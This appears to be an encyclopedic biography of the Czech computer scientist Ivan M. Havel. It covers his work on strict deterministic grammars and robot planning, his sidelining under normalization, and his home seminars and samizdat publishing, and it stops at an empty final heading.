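# Ivan M. Havel: from automata theory to Prague's Center for Theoretical Study

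## Education in Prague and the Berkeley thesis on deterministic languages

Ivan M. Havel (11 October 1938 – 25 April 2021) was a Czech computer scientist, essayist and editor, and the younger brother of the playwright and president Václav Havel. He trained as an engineer in Prague and took a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley in 1971. According to the Center for Theoretical Study's *Extended Curriculum Vitae* (2002), he worked at the Institute of Information Theory and Automation (ÚTIA) of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences from 1972 to 1979, was a programmer-analyst at the firm Terplan in 1980, and wrote programs for Meta, an enterprise of people with disabilities, from 1981 to 1990. From the late 1970s he held seminars in his flat, and from 1979 he ran an unofficial book series, Expedice. In 1990 he helped found the Center for Theoretical Study (CTS), an interdisciplinary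 institute, and became its director. That year he also took over the popular science monthly *Vesmír*, which he edited until 2019.

Four terms from Czechoslovak politics come up throughout Ivan Havel's career. Normalization was the restoration of strict Communist Party control after the Soviet-led invasion of August 1968. Havel was in California when it began. In 2018 interviews for the oral-history archive Memory of Nations (*Doc. Ivan Miloš Havel*), he recalled coming home with the solidarity of 1968 still in mind and finding that people had withdrawn to their cottages and car engines. Charter 77 was a civic declaration of January 1977 that called on the state to respect human rights; Václav Havel was one of its first spokesmen. The StB (Státní bezpečnost) was the secret police. Samizdat means texts that people typed, copied and passed on by hand, outside state publishing and censorship.

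### From a confiscated fortune to an engineering degree

Ivan Havel came from a family of builders. *Ivan M. Havel* (Wohlmuth Markupová, 2017), a biography that runs to 1989, traces the family's fortune to his grandfather, Vácslav Havel, who began building the Lucerna palace in Prague in 1907. Its Great Hall opened in December 1920. Ivan's father, Václav M. Havel, helped plan its reinforced-concrete frame, the first in the city, and later developed the hill of Barrandov with villas and restaurants. The family lost its property after the communist coup of February 1948, but his father arranged to stay on at Lucerna for a while as an employee.

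In 1950 the prestigious Jiří z Poděbrad college expelled Havel and his brother, and the authorities barred them from academic secondary education. Two years later the state made the family leave Prague for a time. Havel learned precision mechanics and, according to Memory of Nations, finished secondary school in the evenings. He then did his military service in Humenné, in eastern Slovakia. Afterward he entered university through his employer, which got him around the earlier ban, and studied automation and computers at the Czech Technical University from 1961 to 1966.

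His thesis there dealt with notations for specifying finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads a string of symbols one at a time, changing state with each symbol, and at the end either accepts the string or does not. From 1966 to 1969 Havel worked at Prague's Institute of Automation and Computing Techniques, and his first papers were also about finite automata. *Regular expressions over generalized alphabet and design of logical nets* (1968) appeared in *Kybernetika*, the journal of the Academy institute where he later worked, and was reviewed in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1973.

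A two-part survey of regular events followed. These are the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise, and regular expressions are formulas for them, in which a* stands for any number of a's, including none. Havel explained in *The Theory of Regular Events I* (1969) that the logician S. C. Kleene had brought the subject to attention thirteen years earlier. The first part treats the subject as abstract algebra. The second is mainly about synthesis, meaning procedures that turn an expression into the transition table of an automaton, and it closes with what Havel considered an almost exhaustive bibliography.

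Databases appear to mix Ivan M. Havel's publications with those of another Ivan Havel, a mathematician who worked on hypercube graphs and the GUHA method (a procedure for generating hypotheses from data). *Author Ivan M. Havel*, the journal Kybernetika's own list, has eight papers published between 1968 and 2008 on automata, regular events, artificial intelligence, robot planning and cybernetics. None is about GUHA or hypercubes. One journal's list cannot settle who wrote papers published elsewhere, but it gives no support to crediting Ivan M. Havel with the GUHA and hypercube work.

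### Grammars, stacks and guessing

Havel was a research assistant at Berkeley from 1969 to 1971. There he moved from studying machines with no memory beyond their states to studying machines with a stack. He received a master's degree in 1970 and a doctorate in 1971 with the thesis "Strict deterministic languages". He did much of the work with Michael A. Harrison, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

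A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol by a string. Some symbols, the terminals, are the letters of the finished text. The others, the nonterminals, are placeholders that the rules go on replacing. Take the start symbol S and the rules

S → aA,  A → aAb,  A → b.

S becomes aA, then aaAb, then aabb. These rules generate the strings aⁿbⁿ, which consist of one or more a's followed by equally many b's. No finite automaton recognises this set, because a fixed number of states cannot keep an unbounded count. A pushdown automaton can recognise it, because it has a stack as well as finitely many states. It can read only the top of the stack, and here it adds a marker for each a and removes one for each b.

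Parsing a string means finding the rules that generated it, which can require guessing. For example, a pushdown automaton can recognize a word followed by its mirror image, such as abba, by stacking the first half and matching the second half against it. But nothing in the string marks the middle, so the automaton has to guess where the second half begins. A parser that simulates these guesses may have to backtrack. A deterministic pushdown automaton never has a choice of moves. For every state q, letter a and top stack symbol Z, it has at most one possible move, counting both moves that read a and moves that read nothing. Such automata accept the deterministic context-free languages. Parsers can handle these languages in time proportional to the length of the input, which makes them attractive for programming languages.

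Harrison and Havel wanted to describe these languages through their grammars. LR(k) grammars already provided one such description. With an LR(k) grammar, a parser that reads from left to right and looks k letters ahead can always determine which rule applies. But the definition of LR(k) involves whole derivations, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a given grammar is LR(k) for some k. The condition in Havel's thesis involves only the rules as written.

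### The partition condition

A partition divides a set into blocks, so that every element lies in exactly one. Write Σ for the set of terminals, V for the set of all symbols of the grammar, and ε for the empty string. *Characterizations of Stack Uniform Strict Deterministic Languages* (1981), a later *Kybernetika* paper that takes its definitions from Harrison and Havel, gives the condition as follows. A partition of V is strict if Σ is one of its blocks and if, for any two rules A → αβ and A′ → αβ′ whose left-hand symbols A and A′ lie in the same block, one of two things holds:

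- β and β′ are both non-empty, and their first symbols lie in the same block; or
- β and β′ are both empty, and A = A′.

Here α is any prefix that the two right-hand sides share, possibly empty, and A and A′ may be the same symbol. A grammar is strict deterministic if it has at least one strict partition. Since a grammar has finitely many symbols and rules, a mechanical search through the partitions can always determine whether it is strict deterministic.

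The partition of the aⁿbⁿ grammar into the blocks {a, b}, {S} and {A} is strict. The terminals form a block, as required. S has only the rule S → aA, and a rule compared with itself always passes because the two remainders are identical wherever it is cut. A has the rules A → aAb and A → b. They share only the empty beginning, and the next symbols, a and b, lie in the same block. The rules differ from that point on, so the comparison ends there. The rules for S and A need no comparison with each other because S and A lie in different blocks. If S and A shared a block, the partition would not be strict, because S → aA and A → aAb both begin with aA, after which the rule for S ends and the rule for A continues.

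Strict determinism is a property of the grammar rather than the language. Most textbooks generate aⁿbⁿ with the rules S → aSb and S → ab. After the shared a, one rule continues with S and the other with b. A strict deterministic grammar would need S and b in the same block of its partition, but all the terminals must form a block by themselves. This grammar is therefore not strict deterministic, although another grammar for the same language is.

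In the aⁿbⁿ example every nonterminal has its own block, so the example doesn't show what blocks are for. *LALBLC*, in which Henry and Sénizergues describe a computer program for comparing automata, contains a grammar that shows this better. Part of it, with shorter symbol names, is B → a, B → xBD, C → b, C → xC and D → a, where B and C are in one block and D is in another. B generates some number of x's followed by one more a than there were x's, and C generates some number of x's followed by a single b. Suppose that either B or C may come next and the parser reads x. The x doesn't determine which of the two is being parsed, but the parser can continue because either B or C may again come next, and the first a or b will determine which it is.

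### Why a* fails, and what an end marker does

A finite automaton can recognise the language a*, but no strict deterministic grammar can generate it. The obvious rules S → aS and S → ε break the strict condition because the second right-hand side is empty and the first is not. Every other grammar fails too, because a* contains both a and aa, and symbols in the same block of a strict deterministic grammar cannot derive both a word and a longer word that begins with it. To prove this, suppose that two symbols in the same block derive w and wx, and compare the first rules used in the two derivations. By the strict condition, the first symbols on the right-hand sides lie in one block. The strings they derive both begin wx, so one is a beginning of the other. By induction on the length of the derivations, the two strings are equal, and so are the two symbols. The same argument then applies to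 each following pair of symbols until both rules end together. Hence x is empty and the two original symbols are the same.

Applied to the start symbol, this means that a strict deterministic grammar never generates two different words where one is a prefix of the other. Languages with this property are called prefix-free. The language of strings aⁿbⁿ with n ≥ 1 is prefix-free because every nonempty proper prefix of such a string, such as aab in aabb, has more a's than b's. The language a* is not prefix-free, since it contains both a and aa.

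Adding a marker $ to the end of every word fixes this. The language a* then becomes $, a$, aa$ and so on, in which no word is a prefix of another. The rules S → aS and S → $ generate it, and their right-hand sides start with the terminals a and $, so the condition holds. The same change makes any deterministic language prefix-free. In the slides *DPDA* (Jančar, 2011), a deterministic pushdown automaton accepts when it reads an end marker with its stack empty.

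Harrison and Havel's central theorem is that strict deterministic grammars generate exactly the prefix-free deterministic context-free languages. One half of the proof turns an automaton into a grammar. If a deterministic language is prefix-free, its automaton can empty the stack as soon as it accepts a word, because no longer word in the language begins with that one. The grammar's nonterminals are triples qZp, meaning "the machine is in state q with Z on top of the stack, and will be in state p when Z has gone". Triples with the same q and Z, which differ only in the final state p, go into one block. For a given q, Z and input letter, a deterministic machine has at most one move. The rules that come from this move satisfy the strict condition: if two of them agree up to some point, their next symbols start from the same state and stack symbol, and if they agree to the end, they have the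 same final state p and therefore the same left-hand side.

For the other direction, one builds a deterministic automaton from the grammar. The 1981 paper does this for a subclass of these grammars. The automaton's state records the current block and the part of the right-hand side already read, but not which nonterminal in the block is being processed.

Harrison and Havel introduced the family in a 1972 conference paper, *On a Family of Deterministic Grammars*. The same year, they published a paper on the machines that read a letter at every move. The main journal article, "Strict Deterministic Grammars", followed in 1973. *On the parsing of deterministic languages* (1974) extended the work to parsing and LR(k) grammars.

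### Later use in the equivalence problem

In the 1960s Seymour Ginsburg and Sheila Greibach asked whether an algorithm can decide if two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same language. No algorithm can decide this for pushdown automata in general, and none can decide whether one language contains the other, even for deterministic automata. If two languages differ, a search through all words in order of length will find one that only one of the automata accepts. The hard part is proving that no such word exists. For decades there were only partial answers, among them the 1981 *Kybernetika* paper, which uses grammars to characterise a subclass for which even containment is decidable.

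Géraud Sénizergues, of the LaBRI laboratory in Bordeaux, proved in 1997 that equivalence is decidable, and received the Gödel Prize for it in 2002. LaBRI's *Automata and formal languages* lists later versions of the proof, including a corrected and generalised one in April 1998 and a simplified one in 2001. The full journal version of 2001 ran to 166 pages, compared with 31 for Colin Stirling's proof of the same year.

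Stirling and Sénizergues both worked with strict deterministic grammars. Stirling's *Decidability of DPDA equivalence* (1999) describes its technique as a tableau system, which builds proofs as trees, for configurations of these grammars. Sénizergues's *The Bisimulation Problem for equational graphs of finite out-degree* defines the grammars in a form adapted from Harrison's 1978 textbook and relies on the fact that the grammar of a deterministic automaton is always strict deterministic. The idea therefore seems to have reached Sénizergues at least partly through the textbook.

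The proofs also have a more direct link to Havel. They compare sums of strings of nonterminals in which the leading symbols always lie in one block. In a footnote, Henry and Sénizergues present this notion as an extension of the "set of associates" from a 1979 paper by Harrison, Havel and Amiram Yehudai on the equivalence of grammars. The blocks let the program LALBLC split some comparisons into smaller ones. To compare A₁S₁ + A₂S₂ with A₁T₁ + A₂T₂, where A₁ and A₂ are different symbols of one block, it can compare S₁ with T₁ and S₂ with T₂ separately, because no word derived from A₁ can be a prefix of a word derived from A₂, or vice versa. The program ends either with a proof that the languages are equal or with a word on which they differ. On three pairs of equivalent automata, one of its strategies found proofs in 0.88, 10 and 11 seconds; on a fourth, somewhat larger pair, it exceeded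 the one-hour limit.

The original proof gave no bound on the running time because it consisted of two searches, one for a proof of equality and one for a difference. *Deciding DPDA Equivalence Is Primitive Recursive* (Stirling 2002) replaced them with a single procedure that had a bound, though an enormous one. Henry and Sénizergues still considered the problem's true difficulty far from understood.

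The theorem does not seem to have needed Harrison and Havel's grammars. In *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars*, Jančar (2010) suspected that strict deterministic grammars were one reason why so few computer scientists understood the existing proofs. His own proof rests on the same abstract ideas but works with trees instead of strings. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (Jančar, 2018) uses the same setting for a more general result, an algorithm for bisimulation equivalence, which is a finer comparison that also makes sense for machines with a choice of moves.

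## Robot planning at the Academy of Sciences and the loss of the post

While he was still at Berkeley, Havel also wrote about robots. *The Concept of Indirectness in Artificial Intelligence* (1972) starts from a 1969 experiment in which a robot at the Stanford Research Institute used a tool. The robot had to push a box off a platform onto the floor. It ran on wheels and could not reach the box directly, but it could move a ramp to the platform and roll up it. Havel wanted to define formally what makes such a task indirect.

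He worked in the situation calculus, which describes a changing world in first-order logic (a logic for stating that all or some objects have certain properties or relations). Every statement specifies the situation in which it holds, so ON(box, platform, s₀) means that the box is on the platform in the initial situation s₀. Actions are functions that turn one situation into another. Axioms give the effects of each action and the facts it doesn't change. A theorem-proving program then tries to prove that there is a situation with the box on the floor. If it succeeds, the proof contains the robot's plan, which is to go to the ramp, move it to the platform, roll up the ramp, go to the box and push it.

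Havel then removed some objects or actions from the calculus, along with the axioms that mention them. A task is indirect with respect to the smaller calculus if its goal is provable in the full calculus but not in the smaller one. He called the removed objects tools and the removed actions tricks. In the example, the ramp is a tool and rolling up it is a trick. Which tasks count as indirect depends on what one removes. Without the ordinary action of going somewhere, even moving the ramp to the platform would be indirect. Havel accepted this and concluded that the line between direct and indirect depends partly on the observer. He did not find a satisfactory way to count levels of indirectness. He thought that using one tool to get another should count as two levels, but that using two tools for separate purposes should not.

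### Automata that accept plans

Havel joined ÚTIA in 1972 and combined robot planning with automata theory there. If actions are letters and situations are the states of a finite automaton, a plan is a string, and the plans for a given goal form a regular language. A single string works as a plan only if the planner can predict every situation. Otherwise the planner needs a branching plan, which leaves some choices open until the robot can observe the situation. A branching plan is a set of strings, and the robot carries out one of them.

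*Finite Branching Automata* (1974) introduces a machine that accepts or rejects whole languages (sets of strings). It resembles an ordinary finite automaton, but instead of final states it has two lists, B₀ and B₁, of pairs (q, A), where q is a state and A is a set of letters. Each prefix w of a word in a language L gives one such pair, in which q is the state the machine reaches after reading w and A is the set of letters that can follow w in L. The machine accepts L if, for every w, this pair is in B₁ when w is itself a word of L and in B₀ when it is not.

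Suppose, for example, that the machine has a single state q, that B₀ contains only (q, {a, b}) and that B₁ contains only (q, ∅). The machine accepts the plan {a, ba, bb}, which at every point either ends or allows both actions. It rejects {a, ba}, because this plan allows only a after b.

By Havel's main theorem, such a machine can recognise a family of languages if and only if the family has finitely many derivatives and is self-compatible. The derivative for a string w consists of everything that can remain of the family's languages after w. A family is self-compatible if it contains every language L that, for each string w, agrees with some member of the family on whether w is a word and on which letters can follow it. The member may be different for each w.

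If two plans in a recognisable family share a beginning, switching from one to the other at that point therefore gives a plan that is also in the family. Some very small families fail this condition, such as the one containing only {a} and {ε, aa}, where ε is the empty string. Switching from the first to the second after a gives {aa}, which is not in the family, so no finite branching automaton recognises it. Each of the two languages forms a recognisable family by itself, so the union of two recognisable families need not be recognisable. The intersection of two recognisable families is always recognisable, and in planning it consists of the plans that achieve two goals jointly.

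Havel credited the idea to the atmosphere at Aarhus University in Denmark, which he had visited in the autumn of 1973. Václav Benda and Kamila Bendová developed the subject further in *On Families Recognizable by Finite Branching Automata*, where they characterised a recognisable family by a finite number of regular languages.

### Describing a world with formulas

Havel developed the logical side of planning with Olga Štěpánková of the Czech Technical University. Their main paper, "A Logical Theory of Robot Problem Solving", appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1976. In 1977 they explained its concepts again and extended them in *Incidental and State-Dependent Phenomena in Robot Problem Solving*. They used "robot" to mean a computer-controlled system that interacts with real surroundings on its own to pursue goals set by a person. Such a system has to perceive its surroundings,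 keep an internal representation of them up to date, and use that representation to plan, which is the task their theory addresses.

A robot rarely has a complete description of its surroundings, so Štěpánková and Havel worked with partial descriptions, which they called images. An image is a set of logical formulas. Some of them, the core, hold in every situation, for example that no box is in two rooms at once. The others describe the current situation. Each action has a condition and a result, both also formulas. The planner may apply an action if it can prove the condition from the current image. The new image then consists of the core and the result. A straight-line plan is a sequence of actions in which the planner can prove each action's condition from the image before it, and the goal from the final image.

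In this simple form, the planner keeps only the core and the result after an action, and loses other facts even if the action did not change them. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged. Štěpánková and Havel solved this by attaching "incidental phenomena" to each action. These are pairs of formulas ⟨A, B⟩ such that if A holds before the action, B holds after it. If A and B are the same, the pair carries an unchanged fact forward, and if they differ, it describes a side effect, such as a room becoming empty when the robot pushes out the last box. The planner uses only the pairs it needs.

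Their example has three connected rooms and four boxes, a, b, c and d, which the robot must bring together in one room. Suppose that the robot and box a start in room 1, box b in room 3, and boxes c and d in room 2. Three actions are enough:

| Action | Condition | Result | Facts carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a from room 1 to room 2 | IN(a, 1), ROBOT-IN(1) | IN(a, 2), ROBOT-IN(2) | IN(b, 3), IN(c, 2), IN(d, 2) |
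| Go from room 2 to room 3 | ROBOT-IN(2) | ROBOT-IN(3) | IN(a, 2), IN(b, 3), IN(c, 2), IN(d, 2) |
| Push b from room 3 to room 2 | IN(b, 3), ROBOT-IN(3) | IN(b, 2), ROBOT-IN(2) | IN(a, 2), IN(c, 2), IN(d, 2) |

All four boxes are now in room 2, so the planner can prove that some room contains them all. It could prove the condition for the third step only because it had carried IN(b, 3) through the first two.

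STRIPS, the planner from the Stanford Research Institute, handled the same difficulty by listing the facts that each action adds and deletes. Štěpánková and Havel described how to translate STRIPS problems into their framework, and their framework into one resembling STRIPS. In this sense the two can solve the same problems. They hoped their framework would be more general and save some memory, since its planner could choose which facts to carry forward.

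### Choices left to the robot

Sometimes the planner can prove that one of two actions is possible, but not which one. A branching plan then includes both. At every point in the plan, the planner must be able to prove that at least one of the listed next actions is possible or, where the plan may end, that the goal holds. The 1976 paper proved that a problem has a branching plan exactly when it is solvable in a corresponding version of the situation calculus. It also proved that a procedure can extract the plan from the proof of solvability. These results connected the search through images with automatic theorem proving.

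A plan can meet this definition and still fail. Štěpánková and Havel gave the example of a robot in room 2 that must go to the room with the box, which is in either room 1 or room 3. The plan "go to room 1 or go to room 3" is logically correct, because one of the two moves must succeed. But the only condition for either move is that the robot is in room 2, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them. One remedy is to add a looking action, after which the robot knows where the box is. Another is to have the robot try room 1 first and go back if the box is not there.

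In a harder case, the planner cannot name the objects in advance. The robot must move the smallest box in rooms 1 and 2 to room 3, which is empty, without knowing how many boxes there are. The plan is to push the smallest box in room 1 into room 2 (or go there if room 1 is empty), and then push the smallest box in room 2 into room 3. This works only if the robot can identify the smallest box in a room when it gets there. The image space could not express such a plan, but a stronger version of the situation calculus could. Štěpánková and Havel took this as support for keeping the situation calculus, which the Stanford group had given up because of the frame problem.

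### Plans with uncertain outcomes

So far, if A held before an action, B was certain to hold after it. Havel and Ivan Kramosil, a colleague at ÚTIA, replaced this certainty with a probability in *A Stochastic Approach to Robot Plan Formation* (1978). For an action φ, they wrote P_φ(A, B) for the probability that B holds after φ if A held before. They treated these probabilities as lower estimates, since neither a robot nor its designer knows every law of the environment. The simplest measure of a plan's reliability is the product of the probabilities for its steps. In the plan with four boxes, if each step has a 0.95 probability of preserving the carried facts, the reliability is 0.95³, or about 0.86.

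In an (ε, δ)-stochastic plan, every branch has a reliability of at least 1 − ε, and the situation at its end satisfies the goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so the goal no longer has to be provable either. If ε and δ are both zero, such a plan amounts to an ordinary plan under suitable assumptions.

Havel and Kramosil also wanted plans with loops. In their example, a robot has to paint a box that is in one of a long row of rooms. If φ means "go to the next room" and ψ means "paint the box", the branching plan for three rooms is ψ, φψ, φφψ. If the number of rooms is unknown, no finite list of branches is enough. They wrote the plan as φ*ψ, with the same star that Havel had used for regular expressions in the 1960s.

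Each repetition brings the robot closer to the box but may also add a risk of failure. If every move fails with probability η, the simple reliability of n moves is (1 − η)ⁿ. For η = 0.01 this is 94 per cent after six moves and 37 per cent after a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero. Havel and Kramosil also considered a measure that takes account of the whole path so far. In their example the chance of failure at the i-th step is η/i², and the reliability never falls below 1 − ηπ²/6, which is about 98 per cent for the same η. Repetition can even help, as when hitting a nail more often makes it safer to hang a picture on it. Whether a loop is an acceptable plan therefore depends heavily on how the steps influence one another, which a designer would have to estimate.

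Havel and Kramosil also outlined a procedure, STAR-PLANNER, for finding loops. It takes branches from an ordinary planner, looks for repetitions, replaces a sequence such as φφφφψ with φ*ψ, and tests the result. They left the hardest step, telling a real loop from an accidental repetition, to rules of thumb they only sketched. They admitted that their paper had more definitions than theorems and was more contemplative than persuasive. They worked through its examples on paper, with no trial on a robot.

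### *Robotika*

Havel's book *Robotika* (1980) is subtitled "Introduction to the theory of cognitive robots". A cognitive robot uses an internal model of its surroundings to act, unlike a machine that repeats fixed movements. This definition fits the three abilities Štěpánková and Havel listed in 1977: perceiving, keeping a representation up to date, and planning with it.

SNTL, the state publisher of technical literature, published the book just as Havel was losing his place in official science. It is unclear why this was possible, but the most likely explanation is that a book printed in 1980 had probably gone to the publisher while Havel was still at ÚTIA. Its technical subject may also have helped. The book could still be discussed in print afterwards, and Bohumila Koželouhová (1983) reviewed it in the philosophical series of the Brno university's Faculty of Arts.

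In a tribute published by the Czech Technical University, Štěpánková and the cyberneticist Vladimír Mařík called *Robotika* excellent and wrote that it had significantly influenced the next generation of technicians. They also credited Havel with helping, from the 1970s on, to shape Czech theoretical robotics and connect it with other countries. Both were friends of Havel writing after his death, so their praise is probably generous. Later lecture slides from the same university provide a little independent support, as they cite Havel (1980) for their definition of an industrial robot as an automatic device that has certain abilities to a larger or smaller degree.

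### From the Academy to Meta

Havel's difficulties at work began soon after he came back from California in 1971. According to Memory of Nations, he lost a job at an "Institute for the Utilization of Computers in Systems" because of Václav Havel's political activity. This is probably the Prague computing institute he gave as his address in the 1972 paper on indirectness. His CV omits the job and lists him at ÚTIA from 1972, so he can't have held it long.

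He had several years of fairly normal scientific life at the Academy. He received the Czechoslovak research degree of CSc. in technical cybernetics in 1974. According to the Center for Theoretical Study, he spent a month at the Banach Center in Warsaw that year and three weeks in the artificial intelligence department at Edinburgh in 1976. He chaired the programme committee of the symposium Mathematical Foundations of Computer Science in 1973 and 1977.

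Charter 77 made such a career more precarious. *Political Unemployment Must be Stopped!* (1978), a dossier from the London-based Committee to Defend Czechoslovak Socialists, reprints a letter in which the Charter movement documented 81 cases of persecution at work, including 19 summary dismissals. Some people were punished for signing the Charter, but two teachers and a driver lost their jobs for refusing to vote for resolutions condemning it. Employers also demoted people or pressed them to resign.

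It is unclear how much pressure ÚTIA put on Havel, or in what form. As the brother of one of the Charter's first spokesmen he was clearly vulnerable, but he did not lose his post at once. The institute's journal, *Kybernetika*, received his papers with Štěpánková and Kramosil in July and October 1977 and published both. After 1978, according to its own list, the journal published nothing by him for thirty years.

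The sources differ on when he left. The CV places him at ÚTIA until 1979 and at Terplan in 1980, while Memory of Nations places him at the Academy until 1980. Both could be right if he left around the turn of the year, but neither gives a month. *On branching and looping. II* appeared in *Theoretical Computer Science* in March 1980 with an Academy affiliation, but journals often print papers months after receiving them, so the affiliation may have been out of date.

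In 1981 he moved from Terplan to Meta, an enterprise of people with disabilities. His programming work there had little to do with his research on automata, but according to Memory of Nations, Meta let him work from home and left him remarkably free to arrange his own time.

He remained active in the profession. The Center for Theoretical Study lists him on the editorial board of the journal *Fundamenta Informaticae* from 1980 to 1990 and on the programme committee of the International Colloquium on Automata, Languages, and Programming every year from 1977 to 1980. He gave invited lectures at a seminar on modern programming in 1980 and at the SOFSEM computing seminars in 1982 and 1988. In October 1989, a month before the revolution, he took part in a CEPES-UNESCO symposium that Štěpánková and Mařík later called groundbreaking. His CV lists no foreign visits, however, between Edinburgh in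 1976 and Berkeley in 1990.

Havel's scientific work before the end of 1989 is described in the CV as "semiofficial", with no explanation. The word fits the 1980s well, when he had a recognised place on an editorial board and at conferences but earned his living as a programmer.

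## Home seminars, samizdat publishing and the 1981 arrest

Ivan Havel came to organised philosophy through his brother Václav, who told him around the mid-1970s about a philosophical salon that the young writer Daňa Horáková held in her flat in Pařížská Street in Prague. Ivan was then at ÚTIA, publishing on robot plans. He began to attend the salon, and when it ended he started his own. At least some of Horáková's guests moved to it.

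### The Mondays

These evenings, known as the Mondays (Pondělky), ran from November 1977 to December 1989. After an irregular start, Havel held them every other week from about the end of September to May or June. Guests met in the living room of his flat on the Vltava embankment, in a house where his family had first settled in 1905. Wohlmuth Markupová describes the room as having a huge window that looks out on Prague Castle.

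Memory of Nations describes the seminars as dealing with various scientific topics, which fits Havel's training, but the speakers were increasingly people he had met through philosophy. Havel himself, the biologist and philosopher Zdeněk Neubauer, and Radim Palouš, a philosopher of education, spoke most often, followed by Jan Sokol, Pavel Materna, Jiří Fiala and Martin Palouš. The theologian Tomáš Halík and a few foreign guests appeared less often. Wohlmuth Markupová's biography includes a full list of the Monday seminars, which takes up nine pages at the end of the book.

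Prague already had home seminars in which a small group studied with one teacher for years. A single lecture at Havel's could not go as deep, but it brought together people who otherwise kept to separate circles. Many of the philosophers were phenomenologists, who start from the way things appear in experience. Their leading figure in Prague, Jan Patočka, had been one of the Charter's first spokesmen and died in March 1977 after long police interrogations. Materna, a logician, had little sympathy for their texts and questioned them critically. A theory that had seemed excellent among friends sometimes proved hard to defend at Havel's. Havel planned some of the evenings as panel discussions from the start.

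For younger guests, the Monday seminars also partly served as an academic conference. They could hear about subjects and approaches that their teachers did not cover, and sometimes found someone they wanted to study with next.

### Expedice

Horáková and Václav Havel had also founded a samizdat book series, Expedice, in 1975. It was one of the first to follow Petlice, which the novelist Ludvík Vaculík had started in 1972. According to *Edice Petlice* (Hanakova, 2020), Vaculík's series eventually reached almost 400 titles. Unofficial series had existed in Prague since around 1950, when Egon Bondy and Ivo Vodseďálek started Půlnoc, which brought out 44 titles, mostly poetry.

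Copying by hand became widespread only under normalization. The Institute of Czech Literature (2021) notes that people were at first uneasy about the word "samizdat" because it was a Russian name for literature banned as a result of a Soviet invasion.

In 1979 Expedice lost both its founders when Václav Havel went to prison and Horáková left for West Germany. Ivan Havel took over as the main organiser. In the Memory of Nations interview *Daňa Horáková*, Horáková recalled firmly deciding to become German because she had seen many emigrants split between two countries.

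Making a book was slow. A typist put carbon paper between thin sheets of ordinary paper and, according to the Institute of Czech Literature, got six to fifteen copies from one typing. Thirty copies of a novel therefore meant typing the whole book two to five times. Some Expedice volumes were easier to produce because helpers duplicated them at the Finance Ministry.

A bookseller's listing on the site of ABAA, the American antiquarian booksellers' association, describes volume 51 of the series, a two-part anthology compiled by the poet Ivan Jirous. The book is a little over eight inches tall and bound in black cloth, with "EE" stamped in the lower right corner of the cover. Olga Havlová, Václav Havel's wife, transcribed and signed it. She probably signed it for legal reasons, since a signed transcript could pass as a private copy. The listing dates the volume to 1975, but that is more likely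 the year the series began.

The uniform binding carried some risk. Smaller samizdat publishers often changed their bindings so that the police could not trace a book to its source, while Expedice and Petlice kept a recognisable look.

The Expedice series covered fiction, poetry, drama and philosophy. Havel remembered the books as works by banned authors and histories written from different points of view, which the state would never have published but which he did not think very objectionable. How he chose among manuscripts and how many titles he finally published are less clear. He kept one copy of every Expedice title, which proved to be a mistake in 1981.

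### Between official and unofficial

Havel wrote an essay on unofficial culture in these years, but Wohlmuth Markupová places him on the border between the official and unofficial spheres. In the 1980s he was one of the leading figures of what Czechs call the grey zone. Its events had the approval of some official body and were often open to the public, but people were careful not to talk about them too much. If word spread, a more dangerous part of the regime might stop the events and make trouble for the organisers.

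One such event was a seminar on mathematical methods in psychology at Charles University, led by the mathematician Miroslav Katětov. Eight to twelve people came, among them Havel, Neubauer, Fiala and the psychiatrist Cyril Höschl. The topics varied widely but nearly always related to mathematics or the human mind.

Havel also gave a larger, public lecture series, "Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics". It took place at the Central House of the Army and moved after a few years to the headquarters of the Czechoslovak Scientific and Technical Society. More than fifty people filled the hall. Havel based the lectures on Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about systems that refer to themselves, and added more thorough explanations from mathematics, logic and computer science. Neubauer sometimes joined him.

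Many well-known paradoxes come from self-reference. The sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true, and true if it is false. Havel enjoyed finding and inventing milder cases, such as "Does this sentence remind you of Agatha Christie?" Bertrand Russell had proposed the theory of types to keep such paradoxes out of logic. It sorts expressions into levels and allows each to refer only to those on lower levels, so no sentence can refer to itself.

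Havel thought that avoiding self-reference altogether would be a mistake, and his example was Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931. Gödel gave every formula of arithmetic a number, so that statements about formulas became statements about numbers. This let him use a controlled kind of self-reference to construct a formula that amounts to "this formula has no proof". If arithmetic is consistent, the formula has no proof and is therefore true, so arithmetic contains truths that its own rules cannot prove.

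M. C. Escher's prints were a different sort of example. In *Waterfall*, water runs along a channel that seems to slope downwards but ends at the top of the fall it came from. Every part looks right, but the parts do not fit together. A viewer who settles on one reading soon notices a detail that supports the other, and so switches between them. Neubauer concluded from such cases that nobody can reach a "God-like position" from which everything is visible at once.

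Havel drew no such general conclusion. His message was that anyone who digs below the obvious precisely and consistently will quite often reach a paradox or a dead end. The individual examples were clear and carefully worked out, but what followed from them together remained vague. At least one philosopher in the audience later found this useful for approaching old disputes, such as the one between free will and determinism.

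### Letters to prison

Václav Havel's imprisonment gave his brother Ivan a more personal reason to study philosophy. Between 1979 and 1982 Ivan wrote him long letters about philosophy, with help from Neubauer, Radim Palouš and the psychologist Jiří Němec. He wrote a good deal himself, but he also often copied out whole pages they had given him. These included their own reflections, their replies to Václav's letters, and short translations from philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Emmanuel Levinas.

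The letters were published in 2010 as *Dopisy od Olgy* (Letters from Olga), a title that answers Václav Havel's famous *Letters to Olga*. They show that a group of philosophers in Prague was reading Václav's letters from prison and sending him material, so he was not thinking entirely alone. Because Ivan Havel wrote them at the time, they are also among the best evidence for what he was reading then.

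Through Palouš he joined Kampademie, a closed philosophical society whose name plays on Kampa, an island in Prague, and "academy". It met every second Monday, alternating with Havel's own seminar, so for much of the year he spent every Monday evening on philosophy.

He and Neubauer also wrote philosophical dialogues between two characters, Sidonius and Sakateka. Sidonius was Neubauer's pen name, and Sakateka was Havel. The friends called some of their writing "fi-fi", short for philosophical fiction, by analogy with sci-fi. They also went on excursions together. Wohlmuth Markupová discusses the excursions and the dialogues under the heading "physical and metaphysical trips". She asks why the two men did this and what it meant to them, and deliberately leaves aside how original their concepts were.

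### Charter 77 and the StB file

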